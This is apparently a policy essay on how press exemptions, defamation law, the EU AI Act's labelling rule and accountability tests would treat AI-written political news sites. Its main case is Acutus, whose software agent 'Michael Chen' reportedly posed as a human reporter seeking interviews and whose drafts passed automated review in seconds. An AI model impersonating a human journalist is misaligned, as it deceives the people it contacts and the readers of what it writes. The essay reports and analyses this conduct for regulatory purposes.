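|---|---|---|---|
| Reads it once | 2 | 240 | 2 |
| Reads it and checks the five riskiest claims | 7 | 68 | 5 |
| Reads it and checks all 20 claims | 22 | 21 | 14 |

An operator who claims that one person fact-checks 300 articles a day is therefore either using "fact-check" loosely or not telling the truth.

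Even an editor with enough time will miss errors. The expert on AI fakes in the Minnesota case missed a citation that ChatGPT had invented. There is little direct evidence from newsrooms, but experiments in other kinds of work are not encouraging. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem chosen because the language model GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't. In an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a good AI tool judged job applications less accurately than those with a worse one, apparently because they relied on it more. If editors behave the same way, they will read less carefully as the drafts improve.

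Software quality may also matter more than review. At the error rate in the US newspaper audit, 41 articles in 100, a site with 300 articles a day would start with 123 faulty drafts, and an editor who caught the problem in 80% of them would still publish about 25. A site with a 4% error rate would publish 12 faulty articles without any review. A rule that rewarded review alone would favour the less accurate site, so a legislature that mainly wants accuracy can't assume that review will provide it. The site with an editor may still be preferable for other reasons, because an editor can notice that a story is unfair or should not run at all, and can explain the decision afterwards.

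An exemption could depend on the ratio of articles to reviewers, which an official can calculate without reading any drafts. Suppose a statute allowed 50 articles a day for each reviewer. A site that turns official election results into a paragraph for every precinct would exceed the limit on election night, even though its sentences come from a template and its numbers from the county. A content farm could stay under the limit by merging ten items into one long article or hiring six people to approve articles without reading them. A newspaper at the limit would lose its exemption by publishing one more article, which a US court might well regard as a penalty for publishing too much.

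The ratio works better as a reason to ask questions than as a limit. A legislature could also require review only for articles in which mistakes do the most harm, such as those that discuss candidates or accuse a named person of wrongdoing. If 30 of the 300 articles fall into those groups, the editor has 16 minutes for each, enough to read it and check 14 claims. The main weakness is that most operators would leave the sorting to software, which may misjudge which articles need human review.

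### Napoli's proposals for the Federal Election Commission

Philip Napoli would keep the wording of the federal exemption but change how the FEC applies it. In January 2025 he recommended that the FEC set a minimum share of budget or staff that an organisation must devote to journalism, actively investigate who owns an outlet, and analyse what some outlets publish over time. That December, Napoli and Asa Royal likewise argued in the *Journal of Information Policy* that the FEC's analysis lacks rigour, and set out steps for improving it.

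The FEC has considered what share of its budget an organisation spends on journalism, but it has never set a threshold. Napoli suggests a minimum of half the budget, or perhaps half the workforce, for "the production and dissemination of actual journalism". Newsrooms that survive by selling other products and services could still qualify under that threshold.

The threshold would exclude an advocacy group with a $10 million budget and a $1 million magazine, however good the magazine, but not a content farm that spends $200 a month on software and hosting and does nothing except publish articles, because its share would be 100%. The staffing version can't be applied to a site without staff. The result would then depend on what counts as "actual journalism", which the FEC has avoided defining for about fifty years.

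Napoli has a better case on ownership. A 2016 complaint alleged that Local Government Information Services, a network of local papers and websites in Illinois, was campaigning for Tonia Khouri, a candidate for the US House. According to the complaint, papers arrived in voters' mailboxes for the first time just before the election and reprinted Khouri's campaign material. The complaint also alleged that the network's publisher, Dan Proft, was chairman and treasurer of a political action committee. The FEC dismissed the complaint in 2019 because it had "insufficient information" about who owned and controlled the publications. Napoli objects that the FEC, unlike a complainant, can compel people to produce documents. He thinks the decision taught political operators to make their ownership as confusing as possible.

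Outsiders can sometimes find out who is behind such a network, but it takes a lot of work that few voters with a complaint could do. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center combined tax filings with software made for investigating cyberattacks to trace the money behind Metric Media, the largest network of conservative local news sites in the country.

With hundreds of unresolved cases, the FEC would struggle to investigate outlets' owners often, and the power to do so could also be used to harass newsrooms. If commissioners pursued every allegation of party control like the one against NPR, they would spend much of their time on established news organisations. Requiring outlets to disclose their owners would help to limit the power, because the FEC could investigate only those that named no owner or whose filings conflicted with public records.

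### What the Metric Media study found

Napoli's third proposal comes from research that he and Royal published in 2022. They plotted the output of Metric Media's sites over several months, separating human-written stories from software-generated ones. For long stretches the sites published almost nothing but automated filler. After the 2020 presidential election, human-written stories surged on sites in states where the result was in dispute, and roughly three quarters of them were about claims of election fraud. Once Congress had certified the result, the number of human-written stories in those states fell by between 64% and 95%.

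The collapse is stronger evidence than the surge, because newspapers also publish more about elections during an election. Afterward, a local newsroom would have gone back to covering schools and roads, but these sites went back to publishing almost nothing written by a person.

But the pattern depended on human writers being expensive. Metric Media apparently used them when it mattered politically and stopped afterwards. An operator with a current language model could publish the same number of fluent local stories every week and hide a political campaign among them. Analysts would then have to check which candidates the stories praised, and in which districts, instead of counting stories.

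Napoli also sensibly says that the FEC should consider the tone of coverage as well as its quantity. He would apply this analysis only to outlets that a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls, because the regulation requires "reasonably equal coverage" of opponents only from them. But the FEC would then have to establish political ownership first, which a network like Metric Media is built to prevent. The results would be more useful earlier, as a reason to investigate the owner.

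### Fact-checkers and "bona fide" news

The regulation exempts a story from the same politically owned outlets only if it is a "bona fide news account", a phrase the FEC has never defined. Napoli tentatively proposes that a story shouldn't qualify if independent fact-checkers have shown it to be false. This is meant to spare government officials from deciding what is true.

The proposal wrongly equates genuine news with accurate news. Good newspapers publish false statements every week and correct them, and a genuine report of a candidate's speech can include a dozen false statements by the candidate. Propaganda can also be accurate. If all 16 of the Kalamazoo Beacon's stories about Sean McCann are accurate, fact-checkers would have no grounds to object to them, but readers still wouldn't know who published them.

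Fact-checkers also tend to choose prominent claims to examine, so they would check a candidate's well-known newspaper far more often than a network that produces 300 obscure articles a day. Moving the decision to a private organisation doesn't remove the constitutional problem either, because the government would still attach a legal penalty to the organisation's verdict. Napoli's other ideas don't depend on this one and would be easier to defend without it.

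To the broader objection that officials shouldn't decide who is press, Napoli replies that they already make similar decisions, such as when they grant postal subsidies or judge whether a broadcast is indecent or an advertisement deceptive. He also quotes Justice Scalia, who welcomed more political speech "so long as the people know where the speech is coming from". Scalia's condition strongly supports disclosure of owners and funders, but it doesn't support having the FEC assess the journalism.

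### How Britain recognises news publishers

Britain's Online Safety Act contains a detailed accountability test. The BBC, the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C and licensed broadcasters of news count automatically as "recognised news publishers". Any other publisher has to meet these conditions:

- Its principal purpose is to publish news-related material, which different people create and for which someone has editorial responsibility.
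- It publishes in the course of a business, which can be a nonprofit.
- It follows a standards code and has a procedure for complaints.
- It has a business address in the United Kingdom and is legally responsible for what it publishes there.
- It publishes its own name and address, and those of whoever controls it.

The largest platforms will normally have to notify a recognised publisher, and let it respond, before they act against its content. A recognised publisher also can't commit the Act's offence of sending false communications.

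The ownership condition is stronger than anything in the US federal exemption, and it would probably have exposed the Beacon's operator or disqualified the site. The editing conditions are weaker, because somebody must be responsible for how the material appears and for the decision to publish it, but the Act doesn't require that person to read it. The requirement that material be "created by different persons" might exclude a site on which one owner runs one program. It would also exclude a careful reporter who works alone, and an operator could satisfy it by having a friend write some of the prompts.

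The publisher can write the standards code itself. The Press Recognition Panel's *Response to Ofcom consultation* (February 2024) criticises the Act for not testing whether a code or a complaints procedure is any good. The panel, which oversees Britain's official system of press self-regulation, illustrates the problem with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), the self-regulator to which the big tabloids belong. Over five years, IPSO investigated 3.82% of the complaints it received and upheld 0.56%, or roughly one in seven of those it investigated. Impress, the only self-regulator the panel has approved, upheld 21.67% over six years.

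The two figures don't allow a fair comparison of the two bodies because Impress's members are mostly small publications that volunteered for stricter rules, as the panel acknowledges. The panel wants only members of an approved regulator to count as recognised publishers. That would make the standards condition meaningful, but at present most newspapers could qualify only by joining Impress, and many would refuse.

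No official keeps a list of who qualifies. According to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025), a reply to a member of the public, the communications regulator had not even drafted one. Under the draft guidance in Ofcom's *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026), platforms would set up a process for publishers to identify themselves. The consultation closed in October 2026, so the definition has hardly been tested in practice. Leaving the decision to platforms keeps the government from licensing newspapers, but Facebook and YouTube could reach different decisions about the same site.

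The status could become more valuable if Britain attaches other benefits to it. In June 2026 the government was considering whether to make platforms give prominence to "trusted" news, according to Reuters' *UK considers forcing social media firms to prioritise trusted news* (2026). Enders Analysis' *Prominence for news online* (2026) calls defining quality news "extremely difficult" and choosing the providers almost as hard. A content farm that wouldn't write a standards code to get advance notice might write one to get prominence.

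### Canada pays for journalists' work

Canada has a more demanding test for a "qualified Canadian journalism organization," which can apply for a tax credit on newsroom wages. The credit is 35% for costs before 2027, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian journalism labour tax credit*. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Qualified Canadian journalism organization* explains that the agency decides which organizations qualify after an independent board advises it on whether the applicant produces original news and follows journalistic processes.

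The credit covers only employees. Under the definition published by the Department of Justice Canada, they must work at least 26 hours a week on average and spend at least 75% of their time on original written news, which includes verifying facts and editing. An editor who checks AI drafts against recordings might qualify if the agency accepts the articles as original.

Content farms have little reason to apply for the credit, because it is 35% of wages and a site that pays no wages would get nothing. In July 2026 the private broadcasters' association, CAB (2026), asked the government to extend the credit to private broadcasters and to count up to $100,000 of each journalist's pay, or at least $85,000. At the lower figure, the credit for one journalist would be worth up to $29,750. An election exemption has no such built-in protection against content farms, since a site can benefit from hiding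 its funders whether or not it employs anyone.

The Canada Revenue Agency's test for journalism tax credits has kept applicants out. Rebel News, a conservative outlet, applied in 2021, and an official found that less than 1% of its items were original news. A judge upheld the refusal, and Rebel planned to appeal, according to Law360 Canada's *Federal Court upholds CRA decision denying Rebel News journalism tax credits*. The agency's guidance describes original news as based on facts and "multiple perspectives". Brian Myles, a newspaper publisher, told a parliamentary committee that applying the existing criteria is enough to keep out misinformation, according to testimony on openparliament.ca.

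He may be right, but under the Canadian method, government appointees judge an outlet's journalism. That is perhaps tolerable for a subsidy, which a newspaper can do without. In US election law, the same method would let officials decide which newspapers may endorse a candidate without filing reports, and a commissioner who thought NPR lacked multiple perspectives would have a legal basis for acting on that opinion.

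To take part in Australia's bargaining system between platforms and publishers, a news business needs annual revenue of more than A$150,000, professional standards and a focus on "core news", according to Australian Competition Law, a reference site. A two-person newsroom might not meet the revenue requirement, though Brown Brothers Media presumably would have met it easily.

### Private certification

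Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, started the Journalism Trust Initiative to certify news outlets based on how they work, without judging their stories. An outlet answers a long questionnaire about its owners, income, editorial rules, corrections and use of algorithms, and publishes the answers. It can then pay an independent auditor to check them.

Certification covers nearly every part of an accountability test without showing drafts to any official. It shares the general weaknesses of audits. The outlet pays the auditor, and because the auditor checks procedures at a single point in time, the certificate can't show how carefully an editor read a particular AI draft months later. The questionnaire and fee are also a bigger burden for a two-person outlet than for a company with a legal department. A content farm could use a chatbot to prepare the paperwork, but it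 would still have to convince an auditor that its editors are real people.

| | Britain | Canada | Journalism Trust Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each large platform | The tax agency, with advice from a board | An independent auditor |
| What people must do | Take responsibility for publication | Work as paid journalists | Follow the procedures that the outlet has published |
| Does anyone judge the journalism? | No | Yes | No, only the process |
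| Easiest way for a content farm to pass | Write its own code and name an owner | Hire journalists, which defeats the purpose | Invent procedures and mislead the auditor |

A US legislature could accept certification as proof of accountability, as long as publishers could also prove it in other ways. If certification were the only way, a private organisation would in effect be licensing the press.

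### Exempt everyone

Some critics would make all these tests unnecessary by giving everyone the same freedom as newspapers, as Commissioners Trainor and Dickerson hoped in the NPR case. A newsletter from the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes most campaign finance regulation, makes the same case and points out that media companies spend money to influence elections "on a large scale", often with openly partisan hosts.

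The paperwork is harder for a small group of volunteers than it would be for the Washington Post, but that does not show that voters gain nothing from it. Readers of a committee's flyer depend on the notice to learn whose opinion it is, which readers of a Post editorial already know. Congress could help the volunteers more directly by raising the spending thresholds.

An accountability test would also partly satisfy these critics. A blogger, an advocacy group or a retired teacher could qualify on the same terms as the Post by disclosing who controls and funds the publication, and nobody would have to decide whether they are real journalists.

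### Keep the format tests

One advantage of format tests is that officials can't easily bend them. Vaguer rules may give officials more room, as a dispute over the television programme *The View* illustrates. US broadcasters that give airtime to one candidate must offer equal opportunities to opponents, except on a "bona fide" news interview programme. In 2026 ABC asked the Federal Communications Commission to confirm that *The View* qualifies for this exception. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, objected that the agency planned to stop deferring to broadcasters' news judgement and would assess, by "some unspecified methodology", whether they had invited candidates for partisan reasons. Napoli cites broadcast regulation as one example of officials coping with difficult decisions about speech, so the dispute somewhat weakens his argument.

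Format tests haven't always limited officials' discretion, though. In the 1980s the FEC denied the exemption to a pamphlet called *Republican Spoken Here*, partly because it didn't resemble a traditional periodical and was funded by political donations instead of subscriptions. In 1996 the FEC noted with approval that *Forbes* came out "at regular intervals in bound form". Commissioners chose which features of a newspaper mattered. A website can now copy most of those features in minutes.

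A format test is hard to abuse because it relies on plain facts. Whether a site has filed its owner's name is also a plain fact, and an official can check it as quickly as the site's layout.

### Deny the exemption to fully automated text

A legislature could instead withdraw the exemption from articles that no person wrote or edited. The principle is appealing because exemptions exist to protect editorial work, and nobody has done any on these articles.

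Enforcing a ban on exemptions for automated text would require proving how each text was produced. AI detectors can't do that reliably enough for individual cases, and operators could avoid the ban by changing a sentence in each article. The ban would be easiest to enforce against newsrooms that label their automated weather reports. It can also remove protection from the wrong articles. At Metric Media, software wrote the filler while people wrote the stories about election fraud, so the ban would have removed protection only from the filler.

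The legislature could avoid the problem of proof by requiring publishers to declare that a person had reviewed each article. That would turn the rule into a review requirement, with the costs and loopholes already described.

### Regulate payment and control

The remaining alternative is to ignore authorship and consider only who paid for political material and who controlled it. The EU's political advertising law already does this in part. Such a rule would treat AI-written and human-written endorsements alike, and it would focus on the information that campaign disclosure is supposed to provide.

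Campaigns can influence news coverage without paying for it. In 2023 the Washington Post found that Republican campaigns in Illinois were using a private online portal to request stories from about 30 local news sites, part of the same network that the FEC had declined to investigate. According to Napoli, campaigns could suggest people to interview, supply the questions, and submit opinion pieces for the sites to print word for word. A law that covered only payment and formal ownership could miss this influence. To cover it, the law would have to define control to include directing particular stories, while still leaving reporters free to accept tips from campaigns, as they routinely do.

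A workable test might be whether the outlet can refuse to publish what it receives. A reporter who gets a tip can ignore it or call the opponent for comment, whereas a site that has agreed to publish whatever arrives through a portal has given up editorial control. The test would be easier to apply to an automated site than to a newsroom, because if a campaign can type instructions into the system and an article comes out, the campaign controls that article.

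The payment half of the rule also doesn't cover owners who pay the small cost of an AI-written site themselves. In those cases, voters would learn who was behind the site only if it had to name its owner.

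## One AI-written political site under each test

The Wire by Acutus, the anonymous news site that appeared at the end of 2025, is a good case for comparing the tests. Outsiders know an unusual amount about how its operator produced the articles and very little about who the operator is.

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI advocacy group Encode, received an email from "Michael Chen" of Acutus requesting an interview about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email gave the full title of an article that Chen was supposedly still researching, and it offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, whose investigation appeared on April 24 in Model Republic. Johnston runs its publisher, the Midas Project, a nonprofit critical of OpenAI. He also says that an anonymous account linked to the same political network targeted him. His conclusions about who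 was behind Acutus therefore call for more caution than the technical evidence, which anyone with a browser could look up.

### What the code shows

Acutus published 94 articles in under four months. Pangram's detector flagged 69% of them as fully AI-generated and 28% as partly AI-generated, and classified the other three as human-written. Even a detector that wrongly flagged 4.5% of human text would produce only about four false positives in 94 human-written articles.

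The site's code, which every visitor's browser downloaded, included parts of its private editing screen. An operator could enter background information "for the AI to use", suggest interview questions, and have the system generate or regenerate a draft. In a file meant for language models, the site promised a "strict zero-hallucination editorial standard", which a newsroom of people would be unlikely to do.

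The site's database was also open and held records of how the system produced each article. An automated reviewer scored articles on criteria such as quotation accuracy and sources, listed problems and proposed corrections. The log recorded when each problem was resolved. The median time from the first resolved problem to the last was 44 seconds, and publication followed a median of 10 seconds later. The site published 42 of the 94 articles while the reviewer's overall status was "needs_revision", although the software may not have updated the status after the corrections.

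A person reading 250 words a minute could read about 225 words in 54 seconds, but the log doesn't show whether anyone had read the draft before resolving the first problem. Press coverage of the investigation differs on how much of the work people did. *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, in Tom's Hardware, calls the process "fully automated", while Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* reports that a human carried out one of the five review steps. Johnston only presumes that a user resolved the problems.

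### What Johnston infers

Michael Chen is probably software. The code refers to a "reporter agent" and an "AI interviewer", and according to one message, the agent's interviews will appear on the screen for review. The detector also classed the email to Calvin as AI-generated. A person could have sent an AI-drafted email under a false name, but that wouldn't explain the fields in the code. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, says in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that Chen contacted it in February about an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

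The evidence about who owns Acutus is weaker, but it points to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public-relations firm whose president, Patrick Hynes, is based in New Hampshire. Only four posts on X had linked to Acutus, and Hynes wrote one and reposted another. Acutus also quoted Hynes praising the state governor's housing policy, without mentioning that a home builders' association on the Novus client list wanted the same deregulation. Another article attacked the companies that manage prescription-drug benefits. It quoted nobody from PhRMA, the drug makers' trade group, but the internal source log for the article listed statements from PhRMA, which is also a Novus client.

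Johnston thought more than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy, for interests as different as cryptocurrency, cinemas and Republican Senate campaigns. That mixture would make sense if the articles promoted a firm's clients. But a New Hampshire Republican might well share articles about New Hampshire Republicans from a site that someone else ran, and two posts out of four is a tiny sample.

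The link to Leading the Future, a super PAC that has campaigned against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation, depends on two more connections. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC. About 15% of Acutus's articles covered AI, and they tended to repeat the super PAC's arguments. But the client list doesn't show what work Novus did for Targeted Victory. PauseAI goes beyond this evidence when it writes that the "trail of ownership" appears to lead to OpenAI.

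### The replies and what came later

Leading the Future replied on X that it had not known about the platform and that a "third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", according to the AI publication Obsolete. The super PAC said it had dropped the vendor. It thereby conceded that one of its contractors had used Acutus, which Johnston had only been able to suggest. It didn't name the contractor, and "used" could mean anything from proposing a subject to running the site. Johnston's article contains no response from Hynes or Novus.

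OpenAI did not answer Landymore's questions before publication. In its June 1 statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC and didn't direct Leading the Future. It also criticised astroturfing, or disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one. The statement doesn't mention Acutus. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given the super PAC Leading the Future $25 million, which OpenAI describes as a personal matter. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, relays a report that Brockman won't fulfil the couple's original promise of $50 million.

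Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's nonprofit advocacy arm, Build American AI, contradicted OpenAI's account. In a text message quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, he listed OpenAI among four funders of the project. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied it. Even if Leamer was right, money for the advocacy arm wouldn't show that anyone paid for Acutus.

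A watchdog has since accused Leading the Future of breaking FEC disclosure rules by routing more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The allegation concerns the super PAC's spending, not the news site. As of August, Acutus was still online but had almost no traffic and had published no new articles since the investigation, according to Plagiarism Today.

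### Four tests on the same facts

The **federal election exemption** covers an organisation that regularly publishes news or commentary. It doesn't apply if a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the organisation, or if the disputed activity isn't ordinary publishing. Acutus would probably qualify because it published nearly every day and apparently used the same system for articles about Senate candidates and articles about nuclear energy.

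It is not known who owned or controlled Acutus. Ownership by Novus or Targeted Victory wouldn't affect the exemption, and Build American AI could probably own the site too, just as the nonprofit Acronym owned Courier Newsroom. But the site would lose the exemption if Leading the Future, a political committee, owned it or controlled it through the vendor. Readers would see the same 94 articles in every case. The FEC lacked a quorum to investigate throughout the months when Acutus was publishing.

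**Defamation** is the hardest of the four to predict. Acutus attacked some critics of the AI industry personally. One article criticised the podcaster John Sherman for suggesting that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. It named the clients of Sherman's video firm and reported asking each of them whether it would keep working with the firm. Johnston doesn't allege that the article was false. But a commenter on the investigation accused Acutus of telling "outright lies" about PauseAI and never correcting them after a complaint.

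Suppose a similar article falsely reports that Dana Reyes, an activist, told listeners to burn down a data centre. Reyes is probably a public figure on this subject and would have to prove actual malice. Approving the article in under a minute doesn't prove it, since a person in a hurry may have no doubts about whether the article is true.

The automated reviewer could help Reyes. Nobody at the newspaper in *Sullivan* had checked the advertisement against its files, whereas Acutus used software that checked its copy and logged objections. If the software flagged the sentence about Reyes as unsupported and a person dismissed the warning, Reyes would have evidence of doubt about that exact sentence. If it flagged only a misplaced comma, or nobody looked at the warning, Reyes would probably lose. Because the log could be used as evidence against it, a cautious operator has a reason to switch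 the reviewer off.

Acutus also offered its articles to other publishers as a free wire service. A newspaper that reprinted the Reyes story would have trouble with the wire service defence, which requires a reputable agency.

**Article 50(4)** of the EU's AI Act requires a label on AI text about matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Acutus stopped publishing before the rule took effect. If the site had run the same articles this autumn and could have foreseen readers in the EU, nearly all the articles would have needed a label. An automated review doesn't count as human review, and the timestamps suggest the kind of cursory approval that the European Commission rejects. The operator could still have avoided the label by showing that a person had checked the facts before the logged review began, but outsiders can't tell whether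 anyone did.

One form of **accountability test** would require a publisher to name a person who answers for the site and to disclose its owner and main funders. Acutus would fail because it discloses none of these, though its operator could supply the names in an afternoon. Under the federal exemption, by contrast, an operator's silence makes a complaint harder to bring.

| | Federal election exemption | Reyes's defamation claim | Article 50(4) | Accountability test |
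|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts as reported | Probably exempt | Reyes probably loses | Label needed | Fails |
| Missing fact | Whether a party, committee or candidate owns or controls the site | Whether anyone saw a warning about the false sentence | Whether a person checked the substance | Who answers for the site, owns it and funds it |
| Acutus names an editor | No change | No change | No change | Still fails, because the owner is hidden |
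| Each article gets 20 minutes of checking | No change | No change, unless the editor had doubts | Flips: no label, if someone holds editorial responsibility | Still fails |
| A campaign pays for an article | Probably flips for that article | No change | No change | Still fails |
| People write everything and the owner stays hidden | No change | Flips if the writer invented the claim | Flips: no label | Still fails |

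### Changing one fact at a time

Naming an editor who does no additional work would not change any of the results. Reyes would still benefit from having someone to sue and to question about the warnings. Without a name, Reyes would probably first have to ask a court to make the hosting company identify its customer. Naming an editor would change the result under a weaker accountability test that required only a responsible person.

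One part-time editor could have checked everything Acutus published, since spending 20 minutes on each of the 94 articles would have taken about 31 hours in total, or less than two hours a week. In 20 minutes an editor can read a 500-word article and check 18 claims at a minute each, which would probably have caught the sentence about Reyes. If it didn't, Reyes's claim would still fail because the editor honestly believed the sentence. The site could then drop the EU label while its owner stayed anonymous to readers.

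Suppose a Senate campaign pays Acutus $2,000 for an article praising its candidate. One payment doesn't give the campaign control of the whole site, but selling favourable coverage to a candidate is hard to describe as ordinary news publishing, so the exemption probably wouldn't cover that article. The operator could reply that paid articles are what the site ordinarily publishes. The FEC's comparison with a publisher's usual output leaves some room for that argument, though accepting it would let any advertiser qualify as press by publishing only advertising. The campaign would have to report the payment, but its report might name only a consultant. Readers and regulators then couldn't tell from the report that Acutus was paid, a problem similar to that of Leading the Future's unnamed vendor.

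If people write everything, the AI label is no longer needed. Reyes's position may improve, because a writer who made up the remark would know it was false. A writer who had misheard the podcast would probably still be protected. The federal result stays the same, and voters would learn nothing more about who was behind the articles on Senate candidates.

Johnston notes that Hynes co-founded the outlet NH Journal in 2010 with other Republican operatives, and that The Hill later reported that some in New Hampshire doubted its independence. A rule about disclosing owners and funders would have applied to NH Journal, unlike a rule about AI-written text.
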